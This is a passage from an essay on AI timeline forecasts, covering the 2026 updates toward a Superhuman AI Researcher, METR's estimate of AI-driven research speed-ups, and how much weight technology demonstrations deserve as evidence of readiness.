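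In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an "Automated Coder" (an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the time horizons METR measures were growing faster than the group had expected. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. An expert's impression is evidence, but outsiders can't check it, and demonstrations also produce impressions of this kind.

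The forecasts hardly changed in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They began to prefer estimates of how much AI was speeding up programmers at leading companies.

Then, on 10 November, the forecast timelines shortened sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group also sees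 a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and the forecasters calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (close to 2^0.8). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

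A result that was so unlikely under a model is a good reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster had given a 20% chance to an alternative model with faster progress, under which the result had a 40% chance, at least 10 times its chance under the first model. After the result, the alternative model's probability would rise to 71% or more. The alternative model and its numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a large change in a forecast after three months is not necessarily an overreaction.

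The size of the change is less certain than its direction. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration on the same scale, its contribution would be 1.2 to 2.4 times across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, forecasters would have much less reason to abandon the August forecasts.

Lifland and colleagues also extended several other trends to check the result.

| Method | Predicted date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
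|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend how strongly gains in general AI capability speed up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, but keep only the runs that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution | February 2027 |

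The dates are close together, but their agreement is weaker support than five independent methods would give, because two of the methods can draw on the same self-reported speed-ups and the full model uses METR's estimate directly. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Unlike a demonstration, METR's estimate is about AI in daily use at a working company, so the forecasters were right to give it more weight than they would give another benchmark score. But the forecast is about a much harder job than the one AI now does. A tool can speed up a team and still depend on people for the parts it can't do, and those parts may take longest to automate. If AI's contribution to the pace of progress stopped growing in early 2027, that would be strong evidence for a later date.

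In February, someone could have used the 65% figure as a permanent discount on the scenario's dates. The forecasters calculated that by November AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. A fixed discount would have missed that acceleration, though progress on other measures may still be behind the scenario.

### When a demonstration deserves more weight

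A demonstration is often much better evidence that something is possible than that it is ready. Suppose experts give a 20% chance that any robot could learn a certain surgical stitch within ten years, and a laboratory then films a robot doing it. If the film had a 60% chance of appearing if the skill is within reach and only a 5% chance if it isn't, it would raise the probability from 20% to 75%, but it might barely change the chance that hospitals will use the robot next year.

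People who decide what to work on therefore have good reason to take early demonstrations seriously. Google hired leaders of the best Urban Challenge teams when a public robotaxi service was still more than a decade away, and that early start helped it open the first one. An investor or regulator who ignored every system until it was ready would start preparing too late.

Some demonstrations should count as evidence that a system is nearly ready. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. The organisers used proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so the developers could neither choose easy cases nor tune the system to the answers. Eight months later DeepMind released the software and about 350,000 predicted structures, and by July 2022 it had released over 200 million. Scientists could use the predictions so soon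 partly because AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score. They could rely on the parts with high scores and test the others in a laboratory.

Doubting a demonstration too much is as serious a forecasting error as trusting it too much. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to a system that is ready on time gets a penalty of 0.81, the same as one who gives a 90% chance to a system that isn't.

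Overestimating and underestimating the chance that a system will arrive can have different costs. If preparing for the system costs £1 million and being unprepared would cost £10 million, it is worth preparing whenever the chance of arrival is above 10%. The forecaster should account for these costs when deciding whether to prepare, not when estimating the probability, because raising the probability to be safe and then also applying a cautious threshold counts the same caution twice.

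A fixed discount can't account for these differences, and it is ambiguous. "Twice as bad in real use" could mean halving the Mercedes robot's successes, which would turn its 96% success rate into 48%, or doubling its failures, which would turn it into 92%. For an agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks, doubling the failures would give an impossible failure rate of 120%. In METR's study of programming agents, the right discount varied widely between projects. For benchmark tasks whose tests reject correct work, the right adjustment is upwards.

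Discounts also go out of date. Someone who learned in mid-2025 that AI had slowed experienced programmers down, and kept applying that result through 2026, would have missed AI taking over most of the coding at leading AI companies.

### Questions to put to any demonstration

- What job is the system supposed to do, by when, and how many failures are acceptable?
- Who chose the task and the conditions, and which tasks did they try but leave out?
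- How many attempts were there, and what counted as a success?
- Who prepared, supervised or rescued the system, and would they be there in daily use?
- Which common problems of the real job never came up?
- Would a system that is years from ready have passed too?
- Can someone catch and undo a mistake before it does harm?
- How did the closest earlier cases turn out, including the abandoned ones?
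- Has the system improved since, and which result would change the forecast most?
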